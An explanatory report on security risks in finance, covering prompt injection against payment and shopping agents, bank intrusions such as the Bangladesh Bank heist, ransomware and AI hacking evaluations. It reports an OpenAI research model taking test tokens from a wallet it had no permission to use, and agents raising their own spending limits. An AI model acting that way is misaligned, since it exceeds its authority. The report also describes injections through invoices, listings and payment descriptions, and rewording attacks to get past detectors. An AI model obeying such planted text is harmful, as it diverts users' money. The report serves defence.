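These errors affect some groups more than others. According to Paravision, which sells a passive liveness check, the DHS found that some active checks had higher error rates among older users. In the face-matching test, a couple of systems failed to extract the photograph from the document more often for some demographic groups than for others. Firc and colleagues' volunteers all came from one broad ethnic group, so the study's 11.1% figure may not hold for all of a bank's customers. People with certain disabilities may also be unable to follow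 instructions to turn their head or cover an eye.

Device attestation excludes people whose phones are too old to support it, and requiring a signed driving licence excludes people who don't drive, unless the state offers another digital identity. A bank that relies on these defences therefore needs another way for customers to open an account, such as a branch appointment, with checks strict enough that impostors don't switch to it.

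## What can go wrong when an AI agent can spend or move money?

After a bank verifies a customer's identity, she may still let a program act for her. In October 2026, banks detected customers' personal AI agents operating in their accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Bonk's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (2026) cites sources at several US banks who said that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. An agent that logs in with the customer's password can do almost anything she can. Anyone whose text the agent reads, such as someone who sends an invoice or lists a product, can try to influence what it does with her money.

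### What agents read and what they can do

Financial firms use language models for research, trading support, compliance analysis, customer service and routine operations, according to *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). The British survey described earlier found that few firms give them much freedom. The harm an attacker can do depends mainly on which tools the agent has.

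| Agent's job | Text from outsiders that it reads | What it may be able to do | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Messages, payment descriptions | Look up accounts, change details, give refunds | Leaked data, false refunds |
| Compliance review | Customers' documents and explanations | Clear an alert or refer it to staff | A suspicious transfer goes through |
| Shopping | Product listings, reviews | Fill a basket and pay for it | The wrong product or too high a price |
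| Payments | Invoices, emails | Prepare payments, sometimes release them | Money goes to a thief |

### An invoice with an instruction in it

Suppose a company tells its agent to pay an invoice from its cleaners, who have written on it that they want to be paid before everyone else. If the agent complies, an outsider has changed the order in which the company pays its bills. This does little harm, but a thief could use the same method to change the amount or the recipient.

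The cleaners' request is an *indirect* prompt injection, because it appears in material the agent reads for its task. In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker talks to the agent directly. An employee with a €1,000 spending limit might claim to be the finance director and tell the agent that the limit doesn't apply.

An agent paying a cleaning company's invoice can't ignore all the text in it, because it needs the amount, the due date and the account number. Even "payable within 14 days" is a kind of instruction, and a legitimate one. A clerk knows which requests a supplier is entitled to make, but a language model has to infer this from the text.

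*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, describes the problem formally. At step *t*, the agent chooses its next action from everything so far:

*a*ₜ = *A*(*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

Here *x* is the user's request, each *o* is something the agent has observed, such as a web page, and each earlier *a* is an action it took. The model receives the request and the web pages in one sequence and cannot reliably treat only the request as an instruction.

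### Why this is not like SQL injection

In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this with *parameterised queries*, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database treats the text only as data.

Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only ever predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers can mark some of that text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the model may still act on it.

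He prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the agent has. He writes that if a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model.

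### How often do attacks on financial agents succeed?

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents in 31 simulated settings covering lending, insurance, securities, payments, money-laundering checks and risk management. Each setting had a working database, permission checks and an audit log, so the researchers could judge an attack by what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

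The settings contained 107 weaknesses modelled on real regulatory violations, such as approving a fraudulent application. The researchers attacked each weakness with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks. In some, they told the agent to ignore its instructions or play a role. In others, they claimed official authority, appealed to the agent's sympathy or disguised the request in code.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses where at least one technique worked |
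|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26% |

The last column is the relevant one when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6.7% chance of success, eight attempts on each weakness would exploit 43% of the weaknesses in Claude Haiku's settings. The actual figure was 26%, so the successes clustered on particular weaknesses, and a firm that finds these by testing can deal with them first.

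Role-playing worked best, succeeding an average of 33% of the time across the ten models, while disguising the request in code worked only 21% of the time. Yang and colleagues also warn that agents come to trust an attacker over a long conversation, and say that gradual escalation succeeded 64.5% of the time against Qwen3-Max. Their own results don't support this warning, because they show a success rate of 38.3%, tied for the lowest of any technique against that model.

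In *FinVault*, the attacker writes the request that the agent receives, as a dishonest customer or employee could. The cleaners' invoice is closer to an experiment in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted instructions in the data that a fictitious banking agent read during 16 tasks, telling it to email the customer's details to a stranger. On average, about 20% of the attacks succeeded, compared with about 15% in a wider test of 48 tasks.

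Most of the models refused to send a password when the instruction asked for nothing else, but they were more likely to send other details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93% of the instructions that did not mention a password. Several models were more likely to reveal a password when the instruction also asked for two other details.

Those models are now old, and some newer ones resist planted instructions much better. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found that recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus followed instructions to promote a product in 3% to 4% of tests, while xAI's Grok models followed them in more than half.

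A bank's real assistant has also proved vulnerable. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a target €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the target asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalised phishing message. The testers' company, Blue41, worked with the bank, and the test was not a theft. Blue41 sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in publicising such flaws.

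### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as a common set of rules for agents that shop and pay. It relies on *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the user wants, what is in the basket and how much the user will pay. Changing the price or the recipient after signing invalidates the signature.

Suppose a customer asks her agent for waterproof running shoes. One shop offers a pair for €80 and another offers a similar pair for €120. The second shop falsely states in its listing that the €80 pair has been discontinued. The agent relies on this and puts the €120 pair in the basket. The customer sees the right kind of shoe at the listed price and signs the mandate. Her signature proves that she approved the €120 pair, but the mandate does not record the false claim that led to her approval.

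Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested the first version of AP2 by attacking a shopping agent they had built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked for outdoor basketball shoes in ten ordinary runs, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, that product came first in all ten runs, and in six of them the product clearly conflicted with the user's request. In another ten runs, an attacker posing as a user asked for other customers' data, and the agent supplied it twice. Ten runs of one shopping task are too few to estimate the first attack's success rate precisely, but chance can hardly explain the change from none to ten.

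Google's second version, released in April 2026, also lets agents buy things while the user is away. Louck and colleagues attacked its sample shopping agent, running on the small Gemini models it was built for, by putting instructions in product descriptions. An instruction to fetch another customer's payment details worked in 90% of 50 tests, up from 32% before the researchers reworded it over three rounds. Instructions to alter the basket, reworded in the same way, worked in 56%, up from 14%. The success rate of a first attempt may therefore understate what an attacker can achieve.

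Their third attack, like the lie about the running shoes, was an information injection, so it contained no command for a model to reject. The false claim led 17 Google models to recommend the more expensive product in 23% to 73% of tests. The rate was 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, which checked availability with the merchant, suggested another option or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand.

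An AI agent that refuses malicious instructions may still act on false information. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes a service listing with instructions for agents to send payments to an attacker's address, supposedly for compliance reasons. Several widely used models obeyed, but the small, older Claude 3 Haiku refused. In Louck and colleagues' tests, the same model acted on false product claims 30% of the time.

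Google's consumer assistant also responded differently to the same sentence depending on where it appeared. When Louck and colleagues pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the claim, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so when the page lacked the claim. A shopping agent gets most of its product information from pages it fetches, so testing it only with text pasted into the chat would miss the problem.

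None of these tests measures how often shoppers lose money. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats to the second version of AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one design. They built their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment.

### Thefts, attempts and accidents

Most public cases of prompt injection are demonstrations, but at least one attacker has stolen a substantial sum. On 4 May 2026, the attacker used a Morse code message on X to trick xAI's chatbot Grok and a trading agent called Bankrbot into sending away 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

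Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that an attacker gave Grok a membership token. The token widened the wallet's transfer rights, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Bankrbot treated public text as permission to spend, so the attacker didn't need a password or a private key. Bankr says about 80% of the stolen money has come back and the rest is in dispute.

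Other criminals are looking for similar opportunities. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency, as Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). The pages are evidence of attempts on real agents, but they don't show that any agent paid.

An agent can also misuse money when no attacker is involved. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI research model needed tokens to test a trading app and took them from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were for a test network and had little real value. Blocking the model's access to the wallet would have prevented this, but filters for planted instructions would not have helped because nobody had planted any.

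### What do the defences guarantee?

*Attack detectors* are unreliable. Yang and colleagues tested three models that screen requests to an agent. The best, Meta's Llama Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks but flagged 30% of legitimate requests. If attacks are rare, nearly every request it flags will be legitimate. The older Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate requests (44%) than of attacks (37%).

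Attackers can also reword their text until it gets past a detector. When Louck and colleagues let language models see a detector's verdicts and try again, the models got 79% of the basket-changing instructions past it. A detector can stop crude attacks and alert staff, but a firm can't rely on it to protect an agent that can release payments.

*Separating trusted from untrusted text* can give a guarantee if ordinary software enforces the separation. In CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, one model plans the work from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside material and returns only the values the plan needs. The cleaners' instruction therefore could not add a step to the plan. But the amount and account number still come from the invoice, so a false account number would get through unless the software compared it with the company's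 records. According to Louck and colleagues, the design also lowers the share of ordinary tasks completed by several percentage points.

*Minimal permissions* limit what an attacker can gain by deceiving an agent. David C, drawing on a discussion between two developers, recommends that an agent have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A supplier may submit a bill but not release the company's money, so an agent that reads invoices should only prepare payments. Separate software should check them against orders and known account numbers before releasing them. This is less convenient for the company because every new supplier needs a separate check.

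*Spending limits* cap the loss even if the agent is completely deceived. AP2 relies on them, and its *Security and Privacy Considerations* states that preventing prompt injection "is infeasible". The limits work only if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present left them empty, while the one for purchases with the user absent filled in an amount range and a list of permitted recipients.

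They then took corrupted purchases made by 27 models and worked out which checks would have caught them:

| What the false text changed | Purchases | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the payment | 634 | List of permitted recipients |
| Price, raised above the listed one | 534 | Limit set at the listed price |
| Extra item added without raising the total | 597 | Comparison of the basket with the listing |
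| Choice of product, in favour of a more expensive one | 567 | Limit too low for that product |

A generous limit can still allow the last kind of fraud. If the running-shoe customer had set a limit of €150, it would have allowed the €120 pair. A shop that took an extra €40 from each of 10,000 such customers would gain €400,000 without exceeding any customer's limit.

The agent must also be unable to change its own spending limit. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that most of the ten models they tested could lift a user's limit when they could read one-time passwords in the user's email, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). If the agent can read the user's email, an emailed code doesn't confirm that the user agreed to the change.

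*Human approval* guarantees a person the chance to stop a payment, but whether she notices a problem depends on what she sees. The running-shoe customer saw a correct basket but not the cheaper pair the agent had rejected. Louck and colleagues propose asking for confirmation whenever the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule caught all 68 purchases that a false claim had made more expensive. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases, all 16 by users who had not stated a budget. People who receive many such requests may start approving them without reading. The rule also misses a bad product that is the cheapest.

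The most dependable way to protect a payment agent is to combine a fixed list of recipients, a limit on total spending, and a rule that any payment to anyone else or above the limit needs approval on a device the agent can't operate. Ordinary software can enforce all three no matter what the agent has read. A shopping agent is harder to protect because its job includes finding new sellers and judging their claims.

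### Who bears the loss?

The first AP2 specification leaves open who is accountable for a wrong payment, naming the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment network as candidates. The mandates are meant to serve as evidence, and disputes are decided under the card networks' own rules. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online summary of the protocol, the specification includes an example of how liability might be assigned. It distinguishes wrong choices that the user approved from those the user did not, and places the loss on the user, the merchant or the card issuer. The agent is blamed only if one of its own important decisions was wrong.

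Under such rules, the running-shoe customer would be in a weak position, because her signature is evidence for the shop even though the shop's lie led to the sale. She might still have a claim against the shop for the false statement, but she would first have to find out that it was false. The listing may have changed by then, and few people would pursue a claim for €40.

The law is less clear when a deceived agent sends money from a bank account. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss when someone else makes an unauthorised electronic transfer. It does not normally protect a customer against transfers by a person she gave access to her account, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank could argue that she gave her agent this access, and she could reply that she never authorised the thief whose text controlled it. The rule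 was written with people in mind and does not settle the dispute. The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling treated an agent's access as its user's own, which might help the bank, but it concerned hacking law.

A company whose agent pays a false invoice is more likely to bear the loss, because its bank followed an instruction that really came from the company's system. The company can try to recover the money from the thief, or from the agent's supplier if their contract allows it. Before letting an agent release payments, the company should check whether that contract and its fraud insurance cover losses caused by a deceived agent. Cryptocurrency owners have even less protection, since no card network can reverse a transfer.

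## How are the IT systems of banks and payment networks broken into?

An intruder in a bank's payment system can send orders in the bank's name, which other banks will usually carry out, whereas a deceived payment agent can spend only the money its owner lets it access. In February 2016, intruders in the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, ordered transfers totaling $951 million in one day.

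### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders usually get into an employee's laptop or a server connected to the internet first, then work their way towards the systems that hold money or data. Many security teams describe intruders' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by an American non-profit organisation. It sorts techniques under 14 aims (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026, *When machines attack*, Bank for International Settlements). Five stages are enough to understand most attacks on banks.

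| Stage | What the intruder does | Controls meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Exploits a vulnerability, tricks an employee or uses a stolen password | Patching, email filters, a second login factor |
| Wider access | Collects more passwords and permissions, and installs a way back in | Minimal permissions, regular credential changes, monitoring software on each computer |
| Movement | Goes from the first computer to more valuable systems | Barriers between parts of the network (*segmentation*) |
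| Theft or disruption | Sends payments, copies data or locks files | Approval by a second person, payment limits, offline backups |
| Concealment | Deletes logs and hides records | Log copies on a separate system, comparison with other banks' records |

If the controls at each of the first four stages independently stopped 70% of intruders, fewer than one in 100 would get through. But a single stolen administrator password may defeat several controls at once. Most of the attacks that security firms detect involve no malicious software and use authorised routes through the network, according to the International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026).

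Defenders also have little time. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they compromised to another, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited by Crisanto and colleagues. If an analyst looks at an alert after 40 minutes, isolating the first computer may no longer be enough.

### A year inside Bangladesh Bank

Bangladesh Bank keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and sends payment orders through Swift. A 2018 FBI affidavit, published by the US Department of Justice, describes how intruders reached the bank's Swift system and attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking group. No court has tested these allegations at trial, but the affidavit draws on evidence from the bank's own computers and gives the most detailed timeline of the attack.

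On 29 January 2015, someone posing as a job applicant emailed 16 addresses at the bank with a link to a résumé. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file over the next four weeks. By March, the intruders had installed a backdoor, in this case a program that let them return. The program's traffic resembled ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many detection systems ignore. In May, someone opened accounts in the Philippines under false names to receive the money.

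The bank had little to stop the intruders from moving through its network. A Bangladeshi police specialist told Das and Spicer of Reuters in 2016 that the bank had no firewall and had connected its Swift computers with second-hand $10 switches. According to the FBI affidavit, the intruders changed a firewall setting, so the specialist may have meant that the network as a whole had no firewall, not that every computer on it lacked one.

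On 29 January 2016, a year to the day after the first emails, the intruders moved to the computer that ran the bank's Swift software. They tried to log in at least four times, once under the name of a South American currency exchange that had no account there. The group was also targeting that exchange and had apparently mixed up the two. An alert about a login attempt under an unknown name could have given the bank six days' warning.

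The payment orders went out on the evening of Thursday 4 February, when most staff had left for the weekend. They came from the bank's own system under an authorised employee's credentials, and Swift authenticated them. Authentication showed where the orders came from but not whether the bank wanted the payments, as with the signature on the running-shoe purchase.

The intruders had also disabled the printer that normally produced confirmations. On Friday, a bank official found no printouts, assumed the printer had failed as it had before, and asked colleagues to fix it. Staff first saw the fraudulent orders on Saturday afternoon. They emailed the New York Fed at an address that its employees read only on weekdays, and calls and a fax also went unanswered. It was Monday evening in New York before the Fed told Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted the intermediary banks. Most of the money sent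 to the Philippines disappeared through casinos.

### What stopped most of the payments?

| Orders | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to the Philippines | $81 million | Paid, mostly never recovered |
| 1 to Sri Lanka | $20 million | Paid, then returned |
| 30 others | About $850 million | Held in New York |

The New York Fed first rejected all 35 orders because they did not name the intermediary banks that would pass on the money. The intruders added the missing details and resent them, and the Fed paid five. It held the other 30 for a sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent, according to Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*.

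Das and Spicer attribute the closer scrutiny to luck. The Philippine bank branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. But they also report that the four payments to the Philippines contained the word "Jupiter", so the word cannot fully explain why the Fed held some orders and paid others. The Fed said its procedures had worked properly and that its clients and Swift were primarily responsible for preventing unauthorised transfers.

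The payment to Sri Lanka failed because the intruders misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". The error prompted the intermediary, Deutsche Bank, and a Sri Lankan bank to contact Bangladesh Bank, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*.

A simple fraud score at the New York Fed could have caught all 35 fraudulent payment orders. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders, fewer than two per working day, and none had paid an individual. On 4 February, the 35 orders arrived within about four hours, most of them for individuals. The Fed had no system for spotting such patterns in real time and typically looked for them the next day. The intruders could not have switched off the score from Bangladesh Bank's systems, because it would have run at the Fed.

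About $15 million has been recovered from a casino owner, and $66.4 million is still missing, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026). In November 2026, the Bangladeshi police failed for the hundredth time to submit their investigation report by the court's deadline. A government panel said in 2016 that it suspected people inside the bank had helped, but it gave no details.

### What Swift changed

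Intruders broke into Bangladesh Bank's computers rather than Swift's central network, but their malware targeted the Swift program on those computers. In April 2016, Swift prepared a software update and warned its users to check their security (Fortune, 2016).

Swift's *Customer Security Programme* now requires every user to implement security controls and report each year whether it complies. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory controls and 6 advisory ones, according to Deloitte. One group of controls restricts internet access, which makes it harder for attackers to reach the payment system from an employee's infected computer.

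Supervisors can see a bank's report, and so can other banks if it gives them access. The bank's partners can ask to see the report before accepting its payments, which gives it a commercial reason to comply. But the bank's own internal auditors can carry out the independent assessment behind the report, and a bank that lacks a control can still file if it gives a date for fixing the problem. The report is therefore useful evidence of a bank's security, but it does not guarantee that intruders cannot reach the bank's Swift system.

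The New York Fed set up a 24-hour emergency line for its roughly 250 account holders, most of them central banks. With such a line, Bangladesh Bank could have alerted the Fed on Saturday, although the five payments had already gone out.

### Ransomware, suppliers and sold passwords

Criminals can disrupt finance without sending a payment. In November 2023, ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, hit the New York unit of ICBC, China's largest bank, which settled trades in US government bonds. The unit disconnected its affected systems, and clients had to send some trades through other firms. The disruption left the unit temporarily owing another bank billions of dollars, so ICBC had to put money into it. Backups help a firm restore its files, but a trading firm also needs a way to settle trades in the meantime.

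In January 2023, ransomware struck ION, a supplier whose software processes derivatives trades for many brokers. Some brokers had to process trades by hand even though nobody had broken into their own networks. The US derivatives regulator delayed its weekly report on traders' positions because firms could not submit their data on time.

A break-in at one supplier can also expose customer data from many banks. In 2025, attackers exploited an unpatched firewall flaw to enter Marquis Software Solutions, a marketing and compliance supplier. They stole data on about 824,000 consumers at 80 banks and credit unions, according to American Banker's *Unpatched software is now the top way into banks*. The data included dates of birth, account information and Social Security numbers, which criminals can use to open accounts in other people's names.

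C&M Software connected smaller Brazilian banks and payment firms to the central bank's payment systems. In mid-2025, thieves used its access to take hundreds of millions of reais from accounts that several of these institutions held at the central bank. Police arrested a C&M employee who, they said, had sold his login details. Limits on what one employee's account could do, and a separate approval at each bank, would have made those details much less useful to the thieves. A patch would not have prevented the theft, and a second login factor would not have helped if the employee had shared that too.

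One of the better-documented intrusions of 2026 targeted government agencies rather than banks. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican agencies, using AI tools for much of the technical work, and copied over 150 gigabytes of data on as many as 195 million people. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the security company Gambit Security found that ordinary controls such as patching, changing credentials, network segmentation and monitoring individual computers could have addressed many of the weaknesses.

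### How do intruders get in most often?

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them in 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors. Exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in.

| Way in | All industries | Finance and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 22% |
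| Phishing | 16% | 20% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 15% |

These figures describe how attackers first got in. Stolen credentials still played a part in 39% of breaches across all industries, according to American Banker, because intruders often steal passwords once they are inside.

In finance, vulnerabilities lead phishing by only two percentage points. With 1,300 confirmed breaches in the sector, a gap that small could easily be chance, even if the breaches were a random sample. Phishing and stolen credentials together account for 35% of the sector's breaches, so a bank that moved money from login security to patching because of the new ranking could become less safe.

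Organisations are also patching more slowly. Verizon found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Workload may be part of the reason, since the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. A bank also has to test a patch before installing it on a payment system, because a faulty patch can cause an outage.

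Suppliers were involved in 34% of breaches in finance, compared with 48% across all industries. Many suppliers leave basic weaknesses open. Only 23% of those Verizon tracked had fully fixed missing or badly configured second login factors on their cloud accounts. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

Insiders accounted for 12% of breaches in finance, down from 22% a year earlier, and most of those cases were accidents. The C&M theft was therefore unusual, but a theft of millions counts the same as a misdirected email in these figures.

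Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised person. Of the sector's 3,809 incidents, 2,509 did not meet that test. A flood of traffic that stops a bank's payments for a day is therefore usually missing from the breach figures.

Estimates of finance's share of attacks also vary by source. The sector accounted for 27% of incidents in IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), close behind manufacturing, but only about 6% of the breaches Verizon counted. Each organisation counts only the cases that reach it, so neither share measures a bank's risk of a break-in.

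### What happens when fraud scoring stops?

When an attack stops the fraud-scoring service, a bank without a fallback must either let payments through unchecked or stop them all.

Suppose the service fails for an hour in which customers make 100,000 card payments, 100 of them fraudulent. As in the earlier example, a fraud costs the bank €400 and blocking an honest payment costs it €20. The model normally catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest payments.

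| Policy | Frauds that pass | Honest payments blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scoring | 20 | About 500 | About €18,000 |
| Let everything through | 100 | 0 | €40,000 |
| Stop everything | 0 | 99,900 | About €2 million |

Letting everything through is far cheaper, as long as criminals do not know about the outage. If they do, they can use as many stolen cards as possible before scoring resumes. With these costs, stopping everything is better once there are more than 4,995 frauds in the hour, about 50 times the usual number. An attacker who caused the outage deliberately could have the cards ready. The bank would not see the increase immediately, because the service that spots fraud is down and customers' complaints arrive much later.

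Holding a large transfer can be worthwhile even when fraud is unlikely. If a short delay costs €20 and fraud would lose the whole of a €50,000 transfer, holding the payment is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 0.04%. The delay may cost far more if the customer is about to complete a house purchase, so staff need a way to release urgent payments after checking them.

A bank can therefore prepare simple rules that run on separate equipment. They might allow small payments at shops the customer has used before, limit each card's daily total, and hold large transfers to new payees. The rules would catch fewer frauds than the model, but they would limit what a thief could take from each account. Few of the ECB's workshop banks had such a plan. Without one, staff might have to make this choice during the outage.

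If the bank's systems do not respond, the card network may approve or decline payments on its behalf, using limits agreed in advance. A bank has no equivalent fallback of its own when the shared settlement system fails. Adrian and colleagues cite an outage of the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025 and a fault in the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023 as disruptions that affected core markets. Both were technical failures rather than attacks. A bank's fraud model can keep scoring payments during such an outage, but the payments it approves have to wait to be settled.

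## How far does AI change attacks on financial IT, and could one spread across the system?

A fault in a shared settlement system can hold up payments at many banks at once, and AI is making it easier to find faults that attackers could use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier AI model, but gave it only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for public release. Newer models have since broken into much better protected test networks. It is harder to say whether such a model could help bring down many banks at once, because the evidence comes mostly from technical failures and from reasoning about how banks depend on one another.

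### The spring 2026 tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in two ways. One uses *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the model must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on the hardest of these tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, 71.4%. An earlier AISI report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, put Mythos Preview at 73%, which is higher than GPT-5.5's score, so the small gap between the two models means little. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at this level.

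The second kind of test is a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, in which the model must steal passwords from browsers and password databases, move through a company network and finally reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

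AISI has since reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance. The later version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a power plant, which the April version could not finish.

*ExploitGym* tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Each of its 898 tasks gives the model evidence of a real vulnerability. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15, so even the best of the three failed on about five tasks in six. Opus 4.6 could already find unknown flaws in complex software, so the tenfold improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

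### Newer models

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the range took five months to build, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI reports the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

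| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (later version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

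The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

Tests on real software and hardware also show a large but less complete improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

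GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on the exploit test ExploitGym, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. The spring figure for Mythos Preview was 17%, but the two tests may have used different settings. The post also says that GPT-6 Astra solved all of another exploit test, ExploitBench, but only 39% of a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, so the lower figure is the better guide to how it would handle a flaw that a bank has only just heard about.

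### What the tests leave out

The spring ranges had no active defenders or detection software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally trigger an alert. The ranges also had fewer computers, users and files than a real company's network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

Zero Energy addresses the objection about weak defences, but not every objection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Zero Energy was also a single network, so the model's twelve successes show that it can reliably break into that network, but they are much weaker evidence that it could break into a bank with other software and tens of thousands of computers.

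AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which a user of the public version would have to get around. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that in the company's own tests of such attempts, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of getting at least one answer. But a long attack needs many answers, and OpenAI monitors risky accounts more closely.

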